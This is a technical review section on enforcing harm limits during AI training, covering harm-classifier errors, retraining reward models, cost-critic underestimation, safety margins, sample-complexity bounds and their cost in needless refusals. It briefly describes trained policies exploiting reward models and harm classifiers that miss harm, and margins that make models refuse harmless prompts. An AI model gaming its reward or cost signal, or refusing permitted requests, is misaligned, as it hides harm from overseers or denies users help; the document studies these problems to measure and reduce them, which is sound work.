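Before training, Lee, Moon and colleagues found that Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 passed 29 of the 267 with similar confidence, including 15 of the 30 that Jev had missed. If the two classifiers made mistakes independently, it would have missed only about 3 of those 30. After training, people labelled 10 of the answers that Jev confidently passed as harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of these, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one.

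Adding more judges does not solve the problem, because judges can make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were still consistently wrong. When all the other judges had mislabelled an answer, one judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% and another's from 51% to 23%. Agreement between classifiers is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, though a developer can use disagreement to choose outputs for human review.

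The evaluation classifier also loses its independence once the developer uses it to choose among training runs.

### Fresh reference labels during training

The most direct remedy is to label new outputs of the current policy. In the example at the start of this section, the trained policy had a true harm rate of 1.5%, but the estimate using the old error rates was 0.43%. A random sample of 2,000 of its outputs would contain about 30 harmful ones. The exact test for a limit of 1% allows at most 12, so it would almost certainly reject this policy.

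The developer can also use the new labels to update TPR and FPR. With a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 1.5%, the converted limit falls from 2.88% to about 2.09%. But this update is imprecise. The classifier would flag about 18 of the 30 harmful outputs, so the TPR estimate of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.18. The developer learns more from counting harmful outputs directly than from recalculating the limit.

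Recalibration corrects the target, but the penalty still does not apply to harm the classifier misses, so further training can lower the TPR again. To change this incentive, the developer has to retrain the classifier on the new labels, as Safe RLHF does between rounds.

Wolf and colleagues tested how well repeated retraining works for reward models. They used small language models, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the current policy's answers and trained a new reward model. In the first round, the true score became negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large distances. Training on data from all rounds worked better than training on only the latest data.

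Retraining reduced the gap between the learned and true scores, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and a small gap remained. Policies that had already exploited an early reward model were hard to repair. Restarting each round from the original model gave the most reliable results, while continuing from the latest policy often preserved the damage. The study examined helpfulness scores rather than a harm limit, but a cost model trained in the same way faces the same shift in outputs.

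Fresh labels cannot show harm that both the classifier and the annotators miss. Because these labels influence later training, testing the finished policy still requires a separate held-out sample.

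## What if harm has to be predicted over many steps?

A harm classifier labels finished outputs, but an AI agent that edits code or manages files acts in many steps, and an early action can cause harm much later. If the agent deletes a backup at step 3, the damage may appear only when a disk fails at step 40. The training program still has to adjust how likely the agent is to delete the backup at step 3, so it needs a prediction of the later harm.

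### Cost critics

The limit now applies to the total cost of a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\le d .$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $c$ is the cost of that step and $d$ is the limit on the total. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, gives later costs less weight. A *cost critic* $Q(s,a)$ is a network that predicts the discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The training program usually pulls this prediction towards

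$$c+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

which is the cost of the current step plus the critic's own prediction for the next state and action. The critic can therefore learn from single steps, but errors in its later predictions spread to earlier ones.

In Lagrangian training, the critic determines which actions the policy learns to avoid, but the developer can still update the multiplier using the harm observed in finished trajectories. The developer can also test the final policy without a critic by running it many times and labelling the outcomes. The critic's errors matter most when the developer cannot run the policy and must rely on predictions to check whether it stays within the harm limit.

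### Why the predictions come out too low

Suppose ten actions have the same true future harm, and the critic's estimate for each has an independent error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the policy takes the action with the lowest estimate, that estimate is on average 1.54 too low. The average underestimate is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with 100. Each action's estimate is right on average, but the action with the lowest estimate is likely to have a negative error. If one action is far less harmful than the others, the errors rarely change which action is chosen, and the bias almost disappears.

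A developer who keeps the best-looking of many policies faces the same selection effect, but here it can happen at every step. If every later step also had ten equally harmful actions and new errors of this size, the bias would add up to $1.54\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or about 14 for $\gamma=0.9$.

A policy trained with a multiplier weighs cost against reward, so it selects less strongly for low cost estimates. Suppose the ten actions also have equal true rewards, and the reward estimates have independent errors of the same size. The cost estimate of the chosen action is then too low by

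$$1.54\,\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}$$

on average. That is 0.15 for a multiplier of 0.1, 1.09 for a multiplier of 1 and 1.46 for a multiplier of 3. Raising the multiplier, the usual response to excess cost, therefore makes the estimates for the chosen actions more biased.

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in two established methods. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts how far each update can move the policy and uses the critic to predict whether the new policy will meet the limit. PID Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier using the current size and trend of the excess cost as well as its accumulated total, which reduces overshooting. The researchers ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and compared the result with the critic's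 estimate. Both methods' critics consistently underestimated the cost during training.

The simulators supplied exact costs, so labelling errors did not affect this result. A classifier that misses harm would lower the costs the critic learns from, and selection would then lower the critic's estimates further.

### Extra cost near past violations

Gao and colleagues correct the bias with a method called MICE, which adds a penalty near states where the policy recently incurred a cost. It stores those states, finds the ten most similar to the current one and computes

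$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{0.001}{\ell_i^2+0.001}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th stored state. Before rescaling, this extra cost is 3.2 if the current state coincides with all ten, 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from each and 0.10 at a distance of 1. The program adds $\beta c^I$ to the critic's training target. It raises the weight $\beta$ if the critic's estimate is below the cost of sampled trajectories and lowers it if the estimate is above. A shrinking factor eventually removes the extra cost.

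This acts like a safety margin that applies mainly near known danger. According to the paper's theorem, the expected cost of the next policy is at most

$$d-I+\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$I$ is the expected total of the extra costs, $\varphi$ limits how far the policy can move in one update, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the new policy's actions can change the predicted cost in any state. The extra costs lower the bound by $I$, but with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varphi=0.01$ the last term is about $1{,}400\epsilon$, which exceeds 25, the limit in the experiments, once $\epsilon$ is above 0.02. The theorem explains why the extra costs help, but it does not guarantee that a policy stays within the limit.

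The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, with six training runs per method. MICE exceeded the cost limit less than the comparison methods did, and earned similar or higher rewards. In the running tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training. PID Lagrangian earned a higher reward on one of these tasks but broke the limit there. The MICE critic's bias moved close to zero.

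Gao and colleagues also replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants lowered the reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3, probably because a constant raises the estimates of all actions equally and so doesn't correct errors in their ranking. A flat margin inside the critic is therefore a poor substitute for more accurate estimates in dangerous states.

It is less certain that underestimation caused the original violations. MICE raises the estimates and also discourages the policy from returning to dangerous states, and that second effect could reduce violations even if the critic were accurate. The correction also depends on correct cost labels. If a classifier misses a kind of harm, MICE does not store the states where it occurs, and the sampled costs it uses to adjust $\beta$ are too low. Gao and colleagues suggest storing states by their expected total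 cost when individual labels are noisy. This would average out random errors but not consistent ones.

### Ensembles of cost critics

A developer can instead train several critics and use their disagreement as a margin. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, do this for training from a fixed dataset, where the developer cannot run the new policy to check its cost. They point out that errors in the reward critic are harmless if they leave the ranking of actions unchanged, whereas a cost critic also has to get the level right. Their upper confidence bound is

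$$Q^{\mathrm{UCB}}(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)+k\cdot\mathrm{Std}_i\bigl(Q_i(s,a)\bigr),$$

the mean of the critics' estimates plus $k$ standard deviations. If the average of this bound is well below the limit, the program improves only the reward. If it is well above the limit, the program reduces only the cost, and in between it combines the two updates.

The table applies the bound to the ten-action example, with five critics whose errors are independent. In the last column, all five critics also share an error of −1, for example because they learned from labels that miss the same harm.

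| Estimate used to choose the action | Average error | Average error with a shared error of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Mean of five critics | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | +0.7 | −0.3 |

The ensemble reduces the bias from selection because an action is less likely to get a low harm estimate from all five critics by chance. The spread between critics is also useful because it tends to be large where data are scarce and estimates are least reliable. But the spread is the same in both columns of errors because it doesn't reflect errors that all the critics share.

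Critics trained on the same data also have correlated errors, so the spread of their predictions understates even the random part of the error. The developer picks the factor $k$, and $k=1.645$ does not give the 5% failure probability that it would give if the error had a known normal distribution. The developer would have to check the bound against observed costs to find out how often it is too low.

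In four simulated running tasks, the full method of Guo and colleagues kept the cost between 0 and 0.89 times the limit. None of the six methods they compared it with met the limit in all four tasks. CPQ, a method that raises its cost estimates, met it in three but had a very low reward in two of those. These results do not show how much the ensemble helped, because the method also keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data and separately raises its cost estimates.

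### Labels for whole trajectories

Cost critics need a cost for each step, which is expensive to collect from people. If steps are labelled automatically, false alarms accumulate. With the running example's FPR of 2% and independent errors, a harmless trajectory of 50 steps has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Labelling the trajectory as a whole avoids this, but doesn't show which step was harmful.

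Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, infer step costs from such labels with a method called RLSF. An evaluator watches a trajectory and marks each segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. A segment can be a single step or the whole trajectory. RLSF gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. It does this because the natural model multiplies the probabilities that the individual steps are safe, and in long segments this product shrinks towards zero and makes training unstable.

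With enough data, the estimated probability that a step is safe becomes

$$\frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}}+n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The inferred cost is 1 if this probability is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent opens a settings file in 100 segments and goes on to delete data in 60 of them. Opening the file is harmless, but its estimated probability of being safe is 0.4, so RLSF gives it a cost of 1. Deleting data occurs only in unsafe segments and also gets a cost of 1.

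Safe steps can inherit unsafe labels, but unsafe steps never inherit safe ones. The inferred cost of a policy is therefore its true cost plus the discounted number of safe steps that RLSF wrongly counts as unsafe. If the inferred cost is within the limit, so is the true cost. This guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The evaluator labels every segment correctly.
- Whether a step is unsafe depends only on its state and action.
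- The feedback covers every combination of state and action.
- The limit is known, and the classifier reaches the exact optimum.

The guarantee requires correct labels, but because the cut-off is one half, it can still hold when evaluators occasionally overlook a harm. If they independently miss 30% of the segments that contain a certain harmful step, the step's estimated probability of being safe is only 0.3, and RLSF still gives it a cost of 1. If they miss 60%, the step gets a cost of 0 and the policy can take it freely, so the guarantee fails for kinds of harm that evaluators usually overlook.

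The guarantee can also fail when a neural network has to estimate the harm of steps unlike any in the feedback. Chirra and colleagues reduce this risk by asking for labels only on trajectories with enough new states.

Long segments can make the method so cautious that it becomes useless. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, 90% of 10-step segments are safe, but only 0.7% of 500-step segments are, so nearly every step in the longer segments gets a cost of 1. Chirra and colleagues ran into this problem in a driving simulator, where an untrained policy was so dangerous that they had to collect a label for every step.

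The experiments tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks, using a program that generated feedback from the true costs. On 7 tasks, RLSF's performance came within about 80% of the best run of a method with access to those costs. On one task, RLSF's average cost was 41.25, above the limit of 40, even though it received a correct label for every step. The method with exact costs also exceeded the limit, at 41.67, so imperfect optimisation is a more likely cause of the excess than errors in the inferred costs. Since no person supplied labels, the results do not show how human errors would affect RLSF.

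### When the limit is unknown too

Sometimes an evaluator can tell that an agent went too far but cannot state a cost or a limit. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) learns from labels of this kind. It assumes that a trajectory stays unacceptable after its first violation. A network reads the trajectory in order and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors so far is the estimated probability that no violation has occurred yet.

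If four steps have factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.40 and 0.97, their product gives an estimated probability of about 0.38, with most of the drop at the third step. The negative logarithm of each factor measures that step's contribution to the drop. The four values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.92 and 0.03, which a standard constrained method can add up.

The developer chooses the share of trajectories that must be acceptable, which was 90% in the experiments. The program keeps the mean total cost at or below $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105. By Jensen's inequality, this ensures that the average estimated probability is at least 90%, but a policy can reach that average and still exceed the cost limit. If 95% of trajectories have an estimated probability of 1 and the other 5% have one of 0.001, the average is 95%, but the mean cost is 0.35. This makes training stricter than necessary. However, because the constraint relies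 on estimates, a policy can still meet it while doing harm if the network gives harmful trajectories a probability near 1.

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 control tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25. Its average cost was below 25 on all 12, while a simpler method that learned both a cost and a limit exceeded 25 on seven. These averages do not show whether 90% of the trajectories were acceptable, because a policy with an average cost just below 25 can still exceed the limit on many trajectories.

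RLSF exceeded the cost limit in one of the eight tasks used to compare it with TraCeS. However, the labels in this comparison did not fit RLSF's assumptions. They marked a trajectory as unacceptable only after its total cost had crossed the limit, so costly steps in acceptable segments could be labelled safe. The inferred cost could then be too low.

TraCeS used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled trajectories per task, not counting the data for initial training. Each trajectory also had labels at regular checkpoints, up to 50 in the longest tasks. A human evaluator could provide the same information by naming the interval in which the violation first occurred. In a small trial with 100 human-labelled trajectories per run, TraCeS had fewer violations than RLSF and the simpler method. The human evaluators judged whether a simulated runner fell within 150 steps, which is much easier than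 judging whether an agent's actions were harmful.

### Errors in the constraint signal and in the model of the environment

A system can also predict harm by simulating the results of its actions. This requires a constraint signal, which indicates whether a predicted state is safe, and a *dynamics model*, which predicts the states that follow each action. *Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) compares errors in the two. Its planner samples many action sequences, simulates each one and keeps those that best satisfy the constraints. It then samples similar sequences and repeats the process.

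In a side experiment, the planner had to steer a point around an obstacle to a goal without leaving a square workspace. The signal was the distance to the obstacle or boundary, and was negative for violations. The table shows the results over five runs per condition.

| Constraint signal | Dynamics model | Closest distance to goal | Smallest distance to obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 0.23 | +0.67 | Arrives safely |
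| Learned | Exact | 0.23 | +0.68 | Arrives safely |
| Learned from half the workspace | Exact | 3.31 | +0.61 | Stops short |
| Exact plus random noise | Exact | 3.94 | +1.00 | Stops short |
| Exact | 80% speed error | 0.23 | −0.27 | Arrives, with violations in 3 of 5 runs |

Noise made the planner too cautious, whereas noise in a cost critic makes its estimates too low. The probable reason is that the planner judges a sequence by its worst step. If the experiment's noise level of 0.35 is a standard deviation, the lowest of eight independent errors is about −0.50 on average, so a safe path tends to look about half a unit closer to the obstacle than it is. Choosing the best-looking of many sequences has the opposite effect, but that effect was smaller here.

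The planner checked the constraints perfectly, but its dynamics model was wrong, so it checked them at the wrong positions. The simulated path went around the obstacle, while the real path hit it. A more accurate harm label would not have prevented the collision.

The signal learned from half the workspace happened to overestimate the danger elsewhere. One that underestimated it could have caused collisions, so the experiment does not show that errors in the signal are generally safe. In a harder task, the planner pushed a block using a learned dynamics model and learned signals. When avoiding the obstacle had priority over staying in a lane, obstacle violations rose from 0.5% of steps with exact information to 10.4% with the learned models. When the lane had priority, lane violations fell from 10.3% to 3.2%. The planner's settings also differed between the exact and learned versions, so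 the learned models may not fully explain these changes.

An AI agent trained with simulated users or software depends on a dynamics model in the same way. Suppose the simulator's probabilities for what happens next differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$ at every step. Over $T$ steps, the share of trajectories that contain harm can then be up to $T\varepsilon$ higher in reality than in simulation. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and 50 steps, the allowance is 5 percentage points, five times the harm limit in the running example. More labels on simulated trajectories would not reduce it, but the developer could avoid it by testing the policy under supervision in the real environment.

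## What does a safety margin cost, and when does it leave no acceptable policy?

If a safety margin is larger than the harm limit, no policy can meet the enforced limit. A smaller margin still reduces usefulness, because staying further below the limit rules out some rewarding behaviour. The size of this reduction depends on the *slack*, the distance between the harm limit and the lowest harm rate that any available policy can reach. Optimisation theorists call this distance the Slater constant. A harm rate cannot be negative, so with a limit of 1% the slack is at most 1 percentage point.

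### The price of a margin

Suppose a developer has two policies. The useful one earns an average reward of 1.0 and has a true harm rate of 3%. The cautious one earns 0.6 and has a harm rate of 0.2%, so the slack under a limit of 1% is 0.8 points. The developer can mix the two by sending each prompt to one of them at random. If the useful policy gets a share $w$ of the prompts, the mix has

$$\text{harm}=0.2\%+2.8\%\cdot w,\qquad \text{reward}=0.6+0.4\,w .$$

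The limit of 1% allows $w$ to be 0.8/2.8, or 29%, which gives a reward of 0.71. A margin lowers the enforced limit and therefore lowers $w$.

| Safety margin | Enforced limit | Prompts for the useful policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 29% | 0.71 |
| 0.21 points | 0.79% | 21% | 0.68 |
| 0.59 points | 0.41% | 7.5% | 0.63 |
| 0.80 points | 0.20% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Over 0.80 points | Below 0.20% | No mix meets the limit | – |

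At a failure probability of 5%, the running example needs a margin of 0.21 points with 20,000 harmless reference labels and 0.59 points with 2,000. With 2,000 labels, reducing the failure probability to 1% increases the margin to 0.83 points, which rules out every mix of these two policies.

Each percentage point of permitted harm is worth 0.4/2.8, or 0.143, units of reward. That is 14.3 units per harmful output, which is also the value at which the multiplier settles, because at that penalty the two policies are equally good. The price of a margin $M$ is therefore

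$$\text{lost reward}=\lambda M ,$$

or 14.3 × 0.0059 = 0.084 for the wider margin. A developer who trains on the classifier's flags can do the same sum in flags. The multiplier is then 14.3/0.88, or 16.2, the margin is 0.52 points of flag rate, and the product is again 0.084.

This formula is exact only while the trade-off between reward and harm is a straight line. Otherwise, the multiplier at the original limit gives the reward lost to a small margin but underestimates the loss from a large one. Suppose the developer also has a third policy with a reward of 0.85 and a harm rate of 0.8%. At a limit of 1%, the best mix has a reward of 0.864 and the multiplier is 6.8, which implies that a margin of 0.59 points would lower the reward by 0.04. But below a harm rate of 0.8%, the developer has to mix in the cautious policy, and each point of harm removed lowers the reward six times as much. The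 best mix at 0.41% has a reward of 0.688, so the margin actually lowers the reward by 0.18.

A margin smaller than the slack can also leave no acceptable policy. With a margin of 0.59 points, the cautious policy's harm rate is 0.21 points below the enforced limit, but its estimated harm rate can exceed that limit if the calibration set happens to contain too few false alarms. This happens with about a quarter of calibration sets of the smaller size, and almost never with 20,000 harmless labels.

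### What more reference labels are worth

Labels shrink the margin, and the multiplier converts the margin into reward, so a developer can put a value on labels before paying for them. The table uses the two policies and the classifier from the running example.

| Harmless reference labels | Margin | Reward of the best mix | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.59 points | 0.630 | |
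| 4,000 | 0.42 points | 0.654 | 0.024 |
| 20,000 | 0.21 points | 0.684 | 0.030 |
| 200,000 | 0.12 points | 0.697 | 0.013 |

Starting from 2,000 labels, the first 2,000 additional labels raise reward by 0.012 per thousand labels, the next 16,000 by about 0.002 per thousand, and the last 180,000 by less than 0.0001 per thousand. If a labelled output costs 1 dollar and a reward increase of 0.01 is worth 5,000 dollars to the developer, going from 2,000 to 20,000 labels costs 18,000 dollars for a gain worth about 27,000. Going from 20,000 to 200,000 costs another 180,000 dollars for a gain worth about 6,500.

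The same calculation also gives the number of labels needed to keep the loss of reward within a chosen limit. A developer willing to lose at most 0.02 units of reward can use a margin of up to 0.14 points, which requires about 81,000 harmless labels. If the classifier also judges far more than 100,000 outputs, which takes little compute, about 37,000 harmless labels are enough.

More labels do not shrink the part of a margin that allows for bias. In the earlier example that part was 0.34 points, which lowers reward by 0.049 units here. With 2,000 harmless labels, adding it brings the whole margin to 0.93 points, which is more than the slack.

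### A bound for any set of policies

A developer rarely knows the whole trade-off between reward and harm, but a general bound on the lost reward needs only the slack and the reward of the safest policy. In *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022) study learning from a fixed dataset, without trying out new policies. A CMDP, or constrained Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step under a limit on its total cost. They tighten this limit by a margin and state that the lost reward is at most proportional to the margin divided by the slack.

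The appendix of *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) contains a short proof of a bound of this kind. The slack is denoted by $\zeta$.

1. Take the best policy under the original limit. Its harm rate is at most $\alpha$.
2. Mix it with the safest policy, whose harm rate is $\alpha-\zeta$, and give the safest policy a share $M/\zeta$.
3. The harm rate of the mix is at most $(1-M/\zeta)\,\alpha+(M/\zeta)(\alpha-\zeta)=\alpha-M$, so the mix meets the enforced limit.
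4. The best policy under the enforced limit earns at least as much as this mix.

The loss is therefore at most

$$\frac{M}{\zeta}\,\bigl(r_{\text{best}}-r_{\text{safest}}\bigr).$$

With the two policies above and a margin of 0.59 points, the bound is 0.59/0.8 × 0.114, or 0.084, which equals the loss in the table. With the third policy added, the bound is 0.19 and the real loss is 0.18. The ratio $M/\zeta$ is the share of the developer's gain over releasing the safest policy that the margin can remove, which is 74% for a margin of 0.59 points.

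When there is no slack, the bound is infinite. A better algorithm would not help, because Chen, Zhang and Wen prove that every learning algorithm has an average violation above zero on at least one problem without slack. If the safest policy is exactly at the limit, any margin excludes it, and without a margin an estimation error can put the chosen policy over the limit. More data shrink the violation, but only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples.

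### Small violations or none

How much data a learner needs depends on whether its policy may slightly exceed the cost limit. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two versions of the task. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the learner must return a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and whose total cost exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. Under *strict feasibility*, the reward requirement is the same, but the policy may not exceed the limit at all.

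The learner does not know how the environment responds to its actions, but can query a simulator for any situation. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a discount factor $\gamma$, the number of queries it needs is, apart from constants and logarithms,

$$\text{relaxed: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\qquad\qquad \text{strict: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no limit, so a limit that the learner may slightly exceed makes the problem no harder. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat the strict figure in the worst case.

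The strict figure is larger by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$, where $(1-\gamma)\zeta$ is the slack as a share of the largest possible total. If harm can occur in every output and the slack is 0.8 percentage points, that share is 0.008 and the factor is about 15,600. For a harm limit, this comparison greatly overstates the relaxed version's advantage, because the same $\varepsilon$ applies to reward and cost. A developer who accepts a reward loss of 0.05 would also accept a harm rate of 6% under a limit of 1%. A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points for harm would require much more precise estimates in the relaxed version too.

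Vaswani and colleagues explain the role of slack with a two-action example, restated here in terms of harm rates. One action has a reward of 1 and a harm rate above the limit by the amount of the slack, and the other has a reward of 0 and a harm rate below the limit by the same amount. The best policy chooses each action half the time and earns 0.5. Now suppose the learner overestimates the safer action's harm rate by 0.1 points.

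| Slack | Harm rates of the two actions | Safer action's estimated rate | Share it then needs | Lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 1.8% and 0.2% | 0.3% | 53% | 0.03 |
| 0.2 points | 1.2% and 0.8% | 0.9% | 67% | 0.17 |

The same small error causes five times as much loss when the slack is a quarter as large. To keep the loss below a given level, the learner has to estimate harm with an error proportional to the slack. Since errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the slack.

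The algorithm for the strict version sets a margin proportional to the slack times the permitted loss, then collects enough samples to keep the estimation error within that margin. The bound on its loss contains the term $2\lambda M$, twice the loss in the two-policy example. The second $M$ arises because the best policy's estimated cost may be too high by as much as the margin, which pushes the learner that much further below the limit. The algorithm needs a value for the slack, which it can estimate to within a factor of two with extra queries.

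An agent without a simulator must reach a situation before it can observe what happens there. For this harder setting, Liu, Li and Yang prove that an agent with $H$ steps per episode needs about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the relaxed version and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ in the strict one. The strict figure matches the lower bound for learners with a simulator, so the lack of a simulator does not change how the difficulty grows.

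"Zero violation" here describes only the final policy, which is a mix of all the policies the agent used while learning. Some of these can exceed the limit if others are far enough below it. The result therefore allows harmful behaviour during learning, which is acceptable in a test environment but not if real users receive the outputs.

### Staying within the limit while learning

An agent that must obey the limit from its first episode needs a policy that is already known to be safe. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, start from such a policy and its known cost. Their algorithm works in two phases:

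- It runs only the safe policy until a deliberately high estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. With a true harm rate of 0.2% and a limit of 1%, the midpoint is 0.6%.
- It then considers every policy whose high cost estimate is within the limit, and runs the one with the best optimistic estimate of reward.

The high estimate adds a margin to the observed cost of each action in each state. The margin is proportional to one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action there, so four times as many trials halve it. As the margins shrink with more data, the agent can move closer to the limit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy it runs stays within the limit. The total reward it gives up compared with the best policy grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode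 shrinks towards zero.

A second algorithm in the same paper covers the case where the agent knows what cost a safe policy could achieve but has no such policy. It subtracts an explicit margin from the limit and shrinks that margin from episode to episode. The agent does break the limit early on, but the total excess stays below a constant however long learning continues.

In a toy problem with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, and a $\delta$ of 5%, the margin in that proof exceeds the largest possible cost for roughly the first 450 million episodes, so no policy can meet the tightened limit during that time. Liu, Zhou and colleagues foresaw that the tightened problem might have no solution, and use a multiplier because its update is still defined in that case. The multiplier keeps rising and makes the agent more cautious. The theorem shows that a shrinking margin can work, but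 its constants don't help in choosing the size of a margin in practice.

### When the safe policy or the slack has to be estimated

The safe policy a developer starts with may be much closer to the limit than the safest policy that exists. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, write $d$ for the starting policy's distance from the limit and $\rho$ for the safest policy's distance, which is the slack.

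The value of $d$ matters because of how the agent explores. In a method from 2025 that Zuo and Stradi build on, the agent runs a new policy only part of the time and the known safe policy otherwise. If $u$ is an upper bound on the new policy's harm rate and $u_0$ is one for the safe policy, the new policy's share is

$$\frac{\alpha-u_0}{u-u_0}.$$

Suppose the developer splits prompts between a cautious policy and a useful one, with a limit of 1% on the overall harm rate. The developer knows that the cautious policy's harm rate is at most 0.2%, but can only show that the useful policy's rate is below 10%. The useful policy then gets 8% of the prompts. Its share rises to 17% when more data lower its bound to 5%. If the bound reaches the true rate of 3%, the share is 29%, the most the limit allows. If the cautious policy's harm rate is 0.6% instead, the useful policy's share starts at 4% and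 never exceeds 17%.

Zuo and Stradi's algorithm therefore first searches for a safer starting policy, and obeys the limit during the search. It finds one with at least half the possible slack in about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes. If $d$ is 0.1 points and $\rho$ is 0.8 points, that is 125,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. After that, the loss depends on $1/\rho$ instead of $1/d$, which makes its main term about eight times smaller here. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that always obeys the limit can improve on how the loss depends on $d$, $\rho$ and the number of episodes.

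The known policy's cost may be uncertain. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to agents with several goals and requires less information in advance. Given a safe policy with unknown costs, the agent estimates those costs conservatively and never breaks the limit. Without a safe policy, it goes through an estimation phase in which the total violation stays below a constant.

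For a harm limit, the developer could get a conservative estimate from reference labels. If people label 3,000 outputs of the cautious policy and find 6 harmful ones, its harm rate is at most 0.39%, at 95% confidence. The developer can then assume that the policy is at least 0.61 percentage points below the 1% limit, although the true distance is 0.8 points.

### What biased labels do to these results

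None of the six papers allows for a biased harm classifier. Vaswani and colleagues assume that the costs are known, as do Liu, Li and Yang. The other four papers (Chen, Zhang and Wen; Liu, Zhou and colleagues; Zuo and Stradi; and Li and colleagues) let the learner observe noisy costs, but they assume that these observations average out to the true cost. A classifier with a fixed false positive rate breaks this assumption.

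If a developer feeds a classifier's flags into one of these algorithms anyway, the guarantee applies to the measured harm rate. With the low-recall classifier and an unconverted limit of 1%, an agent with a true harm rate of 1.8% could meet the limit in every episode. The running example's classifier flags about 2.2% of even the cautious policy's outputs, so the measured slack is negative. Judged by the measured rate, there is no known safe policy, and the theorems do not apply.

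Converting the limit fixes both problems if TPR and FPR are known and the same for all policies. The measured slack is still only TPR − FPR times the true slack, which multiplies the strict sample bound by 1.3 for the running example's classifier and by 4 for the low-recall one.

A shrinking margin is particularly risky when the classifier misses more harm for some policies than for others. Suppose it understates one policy's harm rate by 0.3 points. Early in learning, the margin is wider than that, and the algorithm rejects the policy. As data accumulate, the margin falls below 0.3 points, and the algorithm can accept the policy even though its true harm rate is over the limit. Violations then begin after a long period without any. To prevent this, the developer has to keep the margin from shrinking below an allowance for this bias, which permanently reduces reward.

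### Needless refusals

A common objection to safety margins is that they reduce reward largely by making the policy refuse harmless questions. To illustrate the size of this problem with the two-policy example, suppose that nearly all prompts are harmless, that reward is the share of them answered helpfully, and that the cautious policy has a reward of 0.6 because it refuses 40% of them. The best mix of the two policies then refuses 28.6% of harmless prompts without a margin and 37.0% with a margin of 0.59 points.

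The margin thus adds 8.4 needless refusals per 100 prompts and prevents 0.59 harmful answers, a ratio of 14.3 to 1, which is again the multiplier. That may be worthwhile if the harmful answers help someone make a weapon, but not if they are merely rude. The developer had already decided that a harm rate of 1% was acceptable, and the margin holds the average at 0.41% only because nobody can measure the rate well enough, so the objection is stronger than the ratio suggests.

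Extra caution also had a downside in two sets of experiments. Pandit and colleagues used a heavier penalty, and Yao and colleagues made a cautious assumption about label noise. Neither group counted the refusals that a statistically computed margin causes in a language model.

The best reply to the objection is to measure harm better, because without the margin the policy would exceed the limit about half the time. With 20,000 harmless labels instead of 2,000, the example's margin adds 3.0 refusals per 100 prompts instead of 8.4. A better classifier also helps. If its FPR were 0.5% instead of 2%, the margin with the original 2,000 labels would be 0.30 points and would add 4.3 refusals per 100 prompts.

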